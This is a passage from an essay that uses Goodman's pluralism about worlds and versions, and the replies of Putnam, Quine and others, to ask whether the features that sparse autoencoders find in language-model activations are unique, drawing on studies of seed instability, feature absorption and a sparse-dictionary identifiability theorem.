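Putnam's own example is a tiny world of two black atoms and one red atom. If you count only atoms, it contains three objects. If you also count every group of two or more atoms as an object, the three pairs and one trio bring the total to seven. Putnam finds it absolutely clear that "There are exactly three objects" and "There are exactly seven objects" describe the same world, even though they look contradictory. He thinks the mistake is to suppose that "object" has a meaning that doesn't depend on how we count.

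The two ways of counting are easy to translate into each other. Someone who counts seven objects can express the other person's claim as "There are exactly three objects with no smaller parts." Someone who counts three can replace "Some object is partly red and partly black" with "There is a red atom and there is a black atom."

Putnam treats points in the same way. Mathematicians use the words "point" and "line" differently in the two systems, so it is much too simple to say that a sentence in one contradicts a sentence in the other. They can translate the theorems of geometry from either system into the other, and also statements about where a particle is. They don't normally translate a sentence such as "points are mere limits", because it is practically true by definition in its own system. On this view, what we lose in Goodman's neutral restatement is a definition and not a discovery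 about points. (Putnam doesn't say that the words change their meaning. He thinks our ordinary notion of meaning is too rough to settle whether they do.)

Goodman would ask Putnam to describe this one world as it is apart from both ways of talking. Putnam grants that nobody can describe the world without describing it, but replies that it doesn't follow that there are only descriptions. Physicists can treat the same physical system as made up of fields or of particles, and it is still a single, real system.

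Declos sees that this sort of reply would block the argument for many worlds. If one person uses "there are" in a generous sense and another in a strict sense, then "There are Fs" and "There are no Fs" can be true together. So Goodman has to insist that the disagreement is more than verbal. In the case of points, it's hard to see what grounds he could have, since two geometers who use the different systems will never disagree about where two lines cross.

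Goodman does have an example that resists translation. In Kolers's experiments with two flashing lights, "A spot moves across the screen" is right as a report of what people see, while "No spot so moves" is right as a report of the physical events. The first report includes a single moving spot, and the second includes two separate flashes. Goodman thinks that if both reports describe the same world, neither the spot nor the flashes can belong to it. But one sentence seems enough to reconcile them: two lights flash in turn, and the viewer seems to see a single spot move between them. Psychologists who write up such experiments have to describe both the flashes and what people see, and they do so without contradicting themselves.

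### Could one of the statements be false?

Donald Davidson and W. V. Quine accepted that Goodman's versions conflict but denied that two conflicting versions can both be true. Putnam reports that Davidson held this no matter how well both versions work. Quine allowed that you might use different versions on different days, but said that you must always count the one you are using as true and the other as false. He thought multiplying worlds was needlessly extravagant. In his 1978 review of Goodman's book for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Goodman's sequence of worlds or versions, which extends to abstract painting and music, "founders in absurdity".

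Quine's alternation is a sensible way to avoid contradicting yourself, but it is an odd account of truth, because points don't change when a geometer switches from one description of them to another. It would be more natural to say that one of the two statements is false, even if nobody ever finds out which. Declos objects that this leads to scepticism, since we could never know which version was true if both had passed every test we could devise. Goodman would object that no fact apart from all versions could make one of them false. But Declos admits that this makes the argument for many worlds depend on a separate and very controversial argument against realism. Anyone who accepts even a weak form of realism can go back to believing in one world.

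How plausible it is that one version is false depends a lot on the example. De Donato-Rodríguez discusses a case from the philosopher Mark Johnston, in which two theories explain the strange behaviour of a known kind of particle. In one theory the cause is undetected particles of type P, and in the other it is undetected particles of type Q. The theories don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be an incredible coincidence if both causes were always at work together. This is a real disagreement about what exists, so it is natural to think that at least one theory is wrong and that a better detector might show which.

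No detector could show whether points consist of lines. In this case, plausibly neither statement is false, but it is doubtful that they really disagree. Goodman needs an example of two statements that conflict without either being false, and his examples tend to meet one of these conditions and fail the other.

### Who made the stars?

Even if Goodman has such an example, it isn't clear what he would have shown. Scheffler (1996), in *Worlds and versions*, points out that Goodman never defines "world" and uses the word in two ways. Sometimes a world is just a right version, so the claim that people make many worlds means only that they make many right versions, which is hardly surprising. At other times a world consists of the things that a right version is about, so people who make a version of astronomy also make the stars. According to Gentile's *Realism, irrealism and truth* (2016), Scheffler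 thought it absurd to claim that we made the stars by making the word "star".

Goodman accepted that a version is different from its world (a description of a bright star isn't itself bright), but he still held that we make worlds by making versions. In 1984, he asked whether a constellation existed before anyone picked it out. If it did, then every arrangement of stars is a constellation, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. He concluded that someone made the constellation by choosing those stars, and that we make stars in the same way, by drawing certain boundaries rather than others. Some object that the stars are much older than we are. Goodman replied that our version places the stars earlier than itself in its own order of time.

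Putnam replies that the words "star" and "Big Dipper" work differently. To learn what "the Big Dipper" means is to learn which stars belong to it. If they turned out to be giant light bulbs installed by aliens, we would say that they weren't really stars, but not that this wasn't really the Big Dipper. No such list fixes what counts as a star. People created the concept of a star, and its boundaries are partly conventional, but they didn't make it true that the concept applies to Sirius. This seems right to me about how the words work, and it preserves the most plausible part of Goodman's example, that people choose their concepts.

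In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Paul Boghossian argues that not every fact can depend on a description. If we make things by drawing boundaries, there must already be something to draw them in, just as you need dough before you can use a cookie cutter. Making a constellation this way requires stars, and marking off stars requires matter. Boghossian concludes that the series must end in something that nobody made by describing it.

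Goodman had already called this sort of question "pertinent but slightly awry". In his view, we combine features with one another rather than impose them on material that was there beforehand, and the combination is the world of that version. De Donato-Rodríguez suggests that Goodman would be quite happy with Boghossian's point, since Goodman does extend construction to the most basic facts, although he allows for different degrees of it. That position is consistent, but it undermines the example of the constellation, which was convincing because the stars were already there to choose from.

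Gentile tries to make Goodman's position less extreme by combining it with an ordinary notion of truth. Even if people construct many worlds, a statement can be true because what it states is so in the relevant world. This would let Goodman distinguish facts from fictions. But on his view those facts are themselves products of a version, so he would still have to explain why some versions produce facts and others don't.

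### Can there be more than one totality?

The word "world" normally covers everything there is, so there can be only one. Goodman raises this difficulty himself, and he also asks where his many worlds are. He answers that they have no location relative to one another. Each world has its own space and time, and only one Earth, so the Earth that stands still and the Earth that moves can't collide.

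Declos explains Goodman's plural "worlds" by comparing it with a phrase such as "the medieval world". When a historian says that the medieval world contained knights and serfs, "world" means whatever the historian's account is about. The historian isn't claiming that nothing else has ever existed. Declos suggests that each of Goodman's worlds is complete from the standpoint of its own version, and that the contradiction arises only if we mix standpoints. This makes talk of many worlds coherent, but it also makes the worlds seem to conflict less.

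He takes more seriously a dilemma from Dutra's *The problem of conflicting truths and Nelson Goodman's ontological pluralism*. Suppose the earth moves in one version and stands still in another. If both versions are about the same earth, that earth must be in both worlds, although Goodman's worlds share no space or time. If they are about different earths, they don't conflict, just as there is no contradiction in having a pleasant neighbour upstairs and an unpleasant one downstairs. But without a conflict, we have no reason to believe in a second world.

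In a later book with Catherine Elgin, Goodman said that the two descriptions are about different earths. Declos thinks Goodman could instead refuse to say whether the earths are the same. If everything depends on versions, then so does whether an earth in one version is the same as an earth in another, and there may be no answer until someone builds a further version that covers both. But Goodman's argument requires an answer, because if we can't ask whether two versions are about the same earth, we can't say that they contradict each other. I think Dutra's dilemma therefore succeeds against the argument, though it doesn't prove that there is only one world.

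### Weak and strong pluralism

Goodman was less attached to the many worlds than this dispute suggests. Near the end of the argument, he imagines a realist, who can't accept that there is no world, and an idealist, who can't accept that all conflicting versions describe different worlds. He finds both views "equally delightful and equally deplorable", because the difference between them is purely conventional. At the start of the book, he similarly says that we can take one world as many or many worlds as one. In practice, he says, we draw the line wherever it suits us.

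This is partly a joke, because he has just argued that nobody can cleanly separate convention from content. He also insists in the same chapter that his talk of many actual worlds isn't merely rhetorical, and Declos accepts this. But if the choice between one world and many is conventional, then someone who speaks of one world with many right versions isn't making a mistake.

We can therefore separate *weak pluralism*, the claim that several right versions exist and need not reduce to one, from *strong pluralism*, which adds that conflicting right versions answer to different actual worlds, or to no world that is independent of versions. Putnam accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one. Boghossian similarly distinguishes the claim that people's needs and interests decide which descriptions they use from the claim that their descriptions create the facts.

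When the network that sorts coloured shapes processes a red square, two features are active in scheme A (colour and shape), but only one is active in scheme B (the diagonal u). "Exactly two features are active" and "Exactly one feature is active" look contradictory, but each is right in its own scheme. A strong pluralist could therefore argue that they are true in different worlds.

But the case is much more like Putnam's three atoms. The two researchers count different things as features, but they can translate each other's statements exactly, and both are describing the same activation, the pair (+1, +1). If one of them changes the colour coordinate from +1 to −1, the activation becomes (−1, +1), and in scheme B, u drops from √2 to 0 and v drops from 0 to −√2. One change to one pair of numbers explains what happens in both schemes, and adding a second world would explain nothing more.

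Strong pluralism wouldn't help anyone choose between the schemes, either. A researcher who believed in many worlds would still have to decide which scheme to use and check whether its labels were accurate, using the same network and evidence as everyone else. If a feature lacks one true meaning, it does so in the weak pluralist sense that more than one scheme or label is right and none has a claim to replace the others.

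Weak pluralism might still be false of a particular network. Schemes A and B tie on accuracy because the example was designed that way, and even they differ in other respects. In a real network, one scheme could be better than every alternative in every way that anyone cares about. No general argument about versions can rule this out, so researchers have to produce the alternatives and compare them.

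## How many ways the same activations can be divided

Researchers have divided the same activations in many ways, often without trying to. They usually get a different dictionary when they retrain an SAE from a different random start or change the number of latents. A disagreement between two dictionaries could mean any of three things, so it doesn't by itself show that a network has many equally right sets of features.

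The dictionaries could be *equally right versions*. They could be *poor recoveries* of a single right version, which would not support pluralism, because two blurred photographs of a face aren't evidence of two faces. Or they could use *different bases* (sets of directions that serve as axes) for the same structure. Different bases would support only the mild pluralism of schemes A and B, which anyone can translate into each other.

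### Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 latents. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights.

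The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to work out which latents to compare. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing the members of two lists, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose made one pairing for each kind of vector and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space of hundreds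 of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. SAEs agreed more when they were trained longer and less when their dictionaries were larger.

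Many of the unmatched latents have a clear interpretation. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent, then scored the explanation by how well it distinguished texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. Explanations of shared latents scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those for unmatched latents also scored well. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its nearest available partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

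The experiment doesn't show that the two dictionaries are rivals, although the result sounds a lot like Goodman. If only one of them has a latent for Supreme Court citations, they don't contradict each other, just as two birdwatchers don't when only one has seen an owl. Perhaps a longer list would include both sets of latents, and each SAE has learned part of it.

A person can also describe accurately what activates a latent even if the latent reflects nothing the model learned, so a good explanation is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents still got high explanation scores, although few reappeared under other seeds.

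### The case for poor recovery

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have given up on consistent features too soon. They used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero. On another layer of Pythia 160M, matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. This is compatible with the figure of 42%, which is the share of latents that pass a threshold rather than an average similarity. They also compared only decoder vectors, trained dictionaries half as large, and reported the settings that gave the most agreement.

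Agreement depended heavily on how often a latent was active. The rarest latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, and the most common had 0.96. Poor recovery would produce this pattern, because an SAE has few examples of a rare feature to learn from.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. Each SAE recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77, mainly because they had more latents than they needed. The comparison with the true features used only the 80 best matches, while the comparison between SAEs used all 160 latents, and several latents could match one true feature about equally well. So two dictionaries can disagree even when there is one correct set of features and both have nearly recovered it.

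Two SAEs can also agree because they started from the same weights, in which case their agreement is little evidence about the network. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a popular public collection, started from the same seed. They think this probably helped an earlier study match features between SAEs in the collection. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal SAEs, a design meant to be more stable, owed their stability to shared starting weights.

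Researchers choosing between kinds of SAE have to weigh how consistently the latents reappear against how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on one layer of GPT-2. With about 62 latents active at a time, only 0.3% of the latents in ordinary SAEs, the kind described earlier, failed to reappear, but these SAEs accounted for only 83% of the variance in the activations. TopK SAEs with 64 active latents accounted for 89%, but about 10% of their latents almost never reappeared.

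### What a larger dictionary adds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, to see what changes with dictionary size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves no features out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

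They tested for completeness by *stitching* latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. This is possible because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its active latents, apart from a constant, so one can add or remove a latent and see whether the error changes. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
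2. If the cosine is below 0.7, classify the latent as novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. If the cosine is higher, swap the latent in, along with any others linked to it by similarity, and take out their counterparts. (If the counterparts stayed, the SAE would represent the same information twice.)
4. Measure the reconstruction error after each change.

Both the additions and the swaps reduced the error on average, and Leask and colleagues used them to go from 768 latents to 12,288. The SAE with 1,536 latents, for instance, has one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latent in the smallest SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When the phrase's latent is active, the error of the smallest SAE rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the SAE that has the latent. The smallest SAE reconstructed the information less well, so it evidently recovered it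 poorly rather than describing it in other terms.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE that reconstructs another SAE's decoder directions instead of activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of a large SAE's 49,152 directions. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

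Large SAEs have such latents because the sparsity penalty favours one latent for a common combination over several for its parts. In the same way, it favoured scheme B's latent for red squares over scheme A's separate latents for red and square.

The claim that large SAEs aren't atomic needs qualification, because the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what is distinctive about "Einstein" is missing from the list of parts. Goodman would also object to the word "atomic" if it meant atomic in itself. He compares being basic to being at rest, and holds that both are relative to a system. "Einstein" could therefore be basic in a large dictionary and compound in a small one.

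But not every choice of parts would have worked equally well. Leask and colleagues found that the meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an SAE with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2's activations. The two procedures used different training data but produced similar parts, which suggests that the activations limit the choice. Both procedures also rewarded sparsity, however, which weakens this evidence.

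### Splitting, absorption and relevant kinds

*Feature splitting* occurs when one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, that split in a larger SAE into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe separate latents for words beginning with lowercase l and uppercase L. They see no great harm in this, because a single latent for both is more useful in some cases and two are more useful in others.

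This is very close to Goodman's composition and decomposition. Paulo and Belrose independently reach a similar idea when they describe feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which we can divide further. Clean splits are the best candidates so far for equally right versions, although they aren't very radical ones. "Begins with L" means the same as "begins with a lowercase or capital L", so the two dictionaries don't contradict each other. Goodman himself says that we don't make a new world every time we take things apart differently.

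Many splits aren't clean. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B that responds to most words beginning with S but not to "short". Another latent responds to "short" and also carries the information about its first letter. They call this *absorption*, because the specific latent has taken over part of the general one's role. Labelling the general latent "begins with S" would hide this exception.

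Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made one feature, which we can call "short", occur only when another, "starts with S", was also present. The SAE's latent for "starts with S" stopped responding whenever "short" was present, and its latent for "short" pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

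The sparsity penalty also causes this. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the activation exactly, and its value is smaller than the combined values of two separate latents. Training therefore favours the single latent, even though the experimenters know it combines two features.

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, but Chanin and colleagues had evidence that the general direction mattered there too. When they set the latent for "short" to zero while the model was naming the word's first letter, the correct answer's lead over the other letters shrank considerably. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent before setting it to zero, the effect was no longer significant. So the model seems to use the same direction for "short" as for other words beginning with S, and the SAE's division hides this. Chanin and colleagues found absorption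 in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

Goodman would point out that a category such as "words beginning with S, except a few" isn't false. The label "starts with S" is still false of the latent, and anyone who relied on it to find every word beginning with S would miss some. Absorption is therefore better evidence of poor recovery than of a second right version.

Choosing a dictionary's size also resembles Goodman's weighting of relevant kinds. The direction for "make sure" exists in GPT-2's activation space whichever SAE we use, but only the larger SAE has a latent for it. Goodman remarks that to stress every syllable is to stress none, which is a good objection to a dictionary with a separate latent for every data point. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which fits Goodman's view.

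One of Goodman's historians can stress the battles of the Renaissance and still get everything right about its art, but a small SAE with no latent for "make sure" reconstructs the activations less accurately when the phrase occurs. Everyone who uses the same measure of error will find the same loss. A larger dictionary may have more absorption, but some of its advantages don't depend on which categories someone prefers.

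### Different bases for a shared space

Gerasimov and colleagues studied the features that appear with some seeds but not others. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in a chosen SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half the latents were stable, and roughly a tenth were unstable.

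Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable latents and groups of unstable latents four times as large, because unstable latents are active less often. Switching off the unstable latents made only a small difference to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions, while switching off the smaller groups of stable latents did far more damage.

Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. So the latents that matter most on average are fairly consistent across independently trained SAEs. But researchers can't simply ignore the rest, because a rare feature can matter a great deal for some purpose even if it matters little on average.

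Individual unstable latents rarely reappear in another SAE, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the region of activation space they occupy does. The main directions among one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as that SAE's own main directions did. This suggests that the SAEs cover the same region with different axes. The region is fairly large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable latents.

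Two SAEs could share a space but no features. Suppose a network represents some quantity as a position on a circle, and uses every position equally often. One SAE has latents that point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another has latents that point to 2, 6 and 10 o'clock. Each can rebuild any point on the circle with at most two latents. Because one set is the other turned by 60 degrees, they have the same average loss. But every latent is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other set, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so by the standard of 0.7 the two SAEs share no features.

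In this case, it would be silly to ask which SAE has found the real features, since both have found the circle. But suppose the network used only the positions at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. The SAE with latents at those positions would need one latent for each input, with a value of 1, while the other would need two, with values that add up to 2. Whether the SAEs are equally good therefore depends on how the network uses the space, and not only on whether one can be translated geometrically into the other.

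Real language models do seem to have structures like the circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days of the week, colours, temperatures and years lie on smooth curved shapes, or manifolds, where neighbouring points have similar meanings. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output changed smoothly too. SAEs of five designs mostly covered these shapes in overlapping patches. Many SAEs represented years with some latents for the final digit and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that training SAEs with different seeds may therefore give "different but equally valid decompositions", and they recommend interpreting the whole shape as a unit. If they are right, some of the disagreement between SAEs comes from comparing patches instead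 of whole shapes.

Different bases and poor recovery can also occur together. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features, 80 of them in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. The other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, although the SAEs' latents for them did tend to lie in the same plane. The SAEs had missed the 20 particular directions that the experimenters used to build the data. Without knowing those directions, we might have concluded that the SAEs had found different but equally good axes for the plane.

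Gerasimov and colleagues then recovered some of those directions by grouping the parts of the activations that the stable latents didn't account for. Their method used the number of directions, which nobody would know for a real model, but the result still shows that the activations contained evidence the SAEs hadn't used. Something similar could be true of GPT-2. Training for longer doesn't seem to solve the problem, since about 8% of the latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their explanation may not apply to every unstable latent.

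### Accidents and choices

Differences between seeds also fit Goodman's pluralism poorly because nobody chooses one seed's dictionary over another's on its merits. Ptolemy and Copernicus had reasons for their systems, and Goodman expected anyone who proposed a new way of sorting things to show what it could do. Most researchers could only say that they used a particular seed's dictionary because it was the one they had trained. The dictionaries differ because an SAE's loss has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change would improve, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

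Researchers can compare SAEs trained from different random seeds and use the results to choose a dictionary, instead of leaving the choice to chance. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. This gave them a reason to prefer the new dictionary, which nobody had for any of the original ones.

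Disagreements about whether to use neurons or SAEs, or about how large a dictionary should be, are much closer to what Goodman had in mind than differences between random seeds are. Each side can say what its scheme is good for, and others can check whether it is right. Arora and colleagues defend neurons as a basis for tracing how a model reaches its output, arguing that neurons are as sparse as SAE latents. Someone who prefers a large SAE can reply that it separates concepts that a neuron mixes, and someone who prefers a small one can point to absorption.

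## What could make one division the correct one

A realist about features thinks that a network has divisions of its own, and that a feature scheme that matches them is better than one that doesn't, even if both describe every activation exactly and are equally useful.

### Natural properties and relevant kinds

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known defence of this idea in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He grants that for any collection of things, such as the Eiffel Tower and all the left shoes in Denmark, there is the property of belonging to it. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so we can't explain why two electrons are alike by counting the properties they share. Lewis concludes that a small minority of properties are *natural*. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and the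 laws of physics are about such properties (mass and electric charge are good candidates). Other properties are natural to a lesser degree, and the longer a property's definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones, the less natural it is.

Theodore Sider extends the idea from properties to the rest of language in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), where he calls the thing that good concepts match *structure*. He imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a flat boundary and blue on the other. The inhabitants have no words for red and blue. They divide their universe along a diagonal instead, and call the two sides "bred" and "rue". Everything they say is true, since the bred region is bred. But Sider thinks they have the wrong concepts, because they miss a division that is really there.

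It's hard not to agree with Sider, but we have an advantage over the inhabitants because he has told us in our own words where the red stops. Goodman preferred to speak of "relevant" kinds, which can be habitual, traditional or devised for a new purpose. If the inhabitants' crops grew only on the bred side, "bred" would be a very useful word. Sider could reply that we had then discovered some further structure through the crops. That seems fair, but then a realist needs evidence for a division besides our familiarity with it.

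Lewis's degrees of naturalness can't provide this evidence, because they depend on which terms the definitions start from. Defining scheme B's diagonals in terms of colour and shape takes definitions as long as those needed to define colour and shape in terms of the diagonals. Lewis took his starting terms from physics. But a chip will multiply and add the numbers of either scheme, so physics doesn't help us choose between them, and a realist about features has to find another basis for the choice.

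### A theorem about sparse dictionaries

The most developed proposal is that sparsity can do it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the widely held idea that an activation is a sum of features. If f(x) is the activation for an input x, they suppose that

f(x) = Az(x)

where A contains M directions, each of length 1, and z(x) lists the strength of each feature for that input. No strength is negative, and nearly all are zero. A headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon might activate features for tennis, for each player and for England, but none for algebraic geometry. M is the size of the dictionary. K, the description length, is the largest number of features that any input needs.

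The equation on its own allows a great many dictionaries. Peng and colleagues narrow them down with three conditions. The simplest is sparsity, which means that K is smaller than the number of dimensions.

There must also be no combination of up to 2K directions that comes close to cancelling out. If one activation had two different descriptions, each with at most K features, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K directions that summed to zero. The condition rules this out, so within a given dictionary each activation has only one sparse description.

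Finally, the features must be *rich*, meaning that every set of K features must sometimes occur together, with strengths that vary freely. If K is 2, the pairs of strengths that occur must not all lie on a finite number of lines through zero. Two features whose strengths always keep the same ratio would fail this test.

Now suppose that someone proposes a rival dictionary with its own well-behaved directions, and that it also reproduces every activation exactly. Peng and colleagues call the rival *efficient* if it meets any one of these conditions:

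- It has the same size and description length as A.
- It has a shorter description length.
- It is smaller, and its description length is less than twice as long.

They prove in Theorem 1 that any efficient dictionary is A with its features in a different order. Therefore no rival dictionary has shorter descriptions, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K features to describe some input. The proofs are machine-checked in the Lean language.

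The case where the rival has the same size and description length is easy to picture when K is 2, so that each dictionary uses two features at a time. The activations that use features 1 and 2 spread out over a plane, and the rival has to cover them with finitely many planes of its own. Because the activations don't all lie on a few lines, one of the rival's planes must be the plane of features 1 and 2. Another must be the plane of features 1 and 3. These two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. Two of the rival's planes can only meet along the direction of a feature they share, so the rival also contains feature 1. The same argument works for every other feature.

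A further theorem shows that in a space of 3,072 dimensions, for almost every choice of A's directions, a rival dictionary with 10% fewer features must use more than 300 of them to represent some input, however small K is.

### The coloured shapes again

Neither scheme A (colour and shape) nor scheme B (the diagonals) meets the theorem's conditions, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them. Because strengths can't be negative, scheme A needs its four-feature form (red, blue, square and circle). Each object has two of these features, so K is 2 and all four directions would have to be independent, but two dimensions have room for only two independent directions. Scheme A isn't rich either, because a feature that is present always has a strength of exactly 1. Scheme B uses one feature at a time, so it only needs each pair of its directions to be independent. But the directions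 for red squares and blue circles lie along the same line.

We can change the example so that the theorem does apply. Suppose red, blue, square and circle each have their own dimension. As long as all the strengths are fixed at 1, there are still only four possible activations, and the sparsest description of them has one feature for each kind of object.

Now let the strengths vary, so that one object is bright red but only roughly square, and another is dull red and perfectly square. Add some shapeless patches of mixed red and blue, and some colourless outlines between a square and a circle, so that every pair of features occurs together. One feature for red squares can't describe both of the first two objects, because it fixes the ratio of redness to squareness. The four features for colours and shapes can describe everything, and by Theorem 1 no other dictionary of four features can do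 so with two at a time. (Peng and colleagues are interested in dictionaries with more features than dimensions, but their proof doesn't depend on that.)

This strengthens the realist's position. The list of objects is sparser in one case and fails completely in the other, and the only difference is how the activations vary, which no researcher decides.

### The recovery principle and its tests

Nobody knows M or K for a real model, and SAEs reproduce activations only roughly. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the *recovery principle*, about dictionaries that are too small to hold all the true features, which they call atoms. Suppose you could have only a few words and had always seen trees next to sidewalks. You might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree by itself, you would have to say something like "sidewalktree without sidewalk", so if you often saw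 one without the other, you would do better with "tree" and "sidewalk". In the same way, a small dictionary that reconstructs the activations about as well as its size allows will contain the most common atoms rather than made-up ones.

More exactly, a dictionary with m latents recovers an atom if the atom is common enough compared with all the atoms outside the top m combined. The result assumes that researchers have set K correctly and that no atom always occurs with another. The guarantee is also rather weak. If an atom's frequency is proportional to the inverse square of its rank, a dictionary of 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only 100 atoms times some constant. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion in simulations.

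Peng and colleagues tested three predictions by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. One prediction was that many features of a small SAE would reappear in every larger one. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger sizes, using the usual threshold of 0.7. But for SAEs with 32,768 latents, the figures were only 48.5% and 38.9%, even though there were just two larger sizes to match. The random seed also mattered. When they retrained an SAE of that size with another seed, 54.5% of its directions found a match.

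The theory is compatible with both low and high rates of persistence, because larger dictionaries contain more rare atoms, which the recovery principle doesn't cover. It leaves a constant unspecified, so it doesn't predict a percentage, and it is hard to say what result would refute its prediction that "many" features persist. The theory does imply that common features should persist more often than rare ones. This held in the larger SAEs, where a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen other latent about 80 to 92% of the time. But an SAE might learn common patterns more reliably even if there were no atoms.

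Peng and colleagues also predicted that SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across five training mixtures, though some of the mixtures overlapped, which probably raised the agreement. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, had a median match of 1% and never more than 15%. So the agreement between SAEs isn't just due to similar texts.

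The remaining and most surprising prediction is that when a general latent splits into specific ones in a larger SAE, it should eventually come back in a still larger one. This happened for words beginning with A. In an SAE with 512 latents, the general latent responded to 96% of the words beginning with "ab". In one with 2,048, it responded to only 24% of them, and "ab" words had their own latent. In the largest SAE, the general latent responded to 95% of them, alongside the specific one.

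This is good evidence that splitting and absorption can be faults of an SAE rather than just finer divisions. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many latents at a time as the largest one, so the main cause was apparently too strict a limit on active latents rather than dictionary size. Someone looking for the atoms must therefore choose the right amount of sparsity without knowing what it is.

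There is also an exception to uniqueness within the theory itself. Suppose a "dog" feature is active only when a "pet" feature is. If their strengths are q and p, then for any positive number λ,

p·pet + q·dog = (p + λq)·pet + q·(dog − λ·pet)

The right-hand side uses a different direction for "dog" and a different strength for "pet", yet it gives the same activation with the same number of features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that each feature is still active on exactly the same inputs. That is reassuring for anyone who labels features by what activates them, but anyone who wants to change an activation along the "dog" direction still has many such directions to choose from. The exception is significant because many concepts come in hierarchies like this one.

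### The case for neurons

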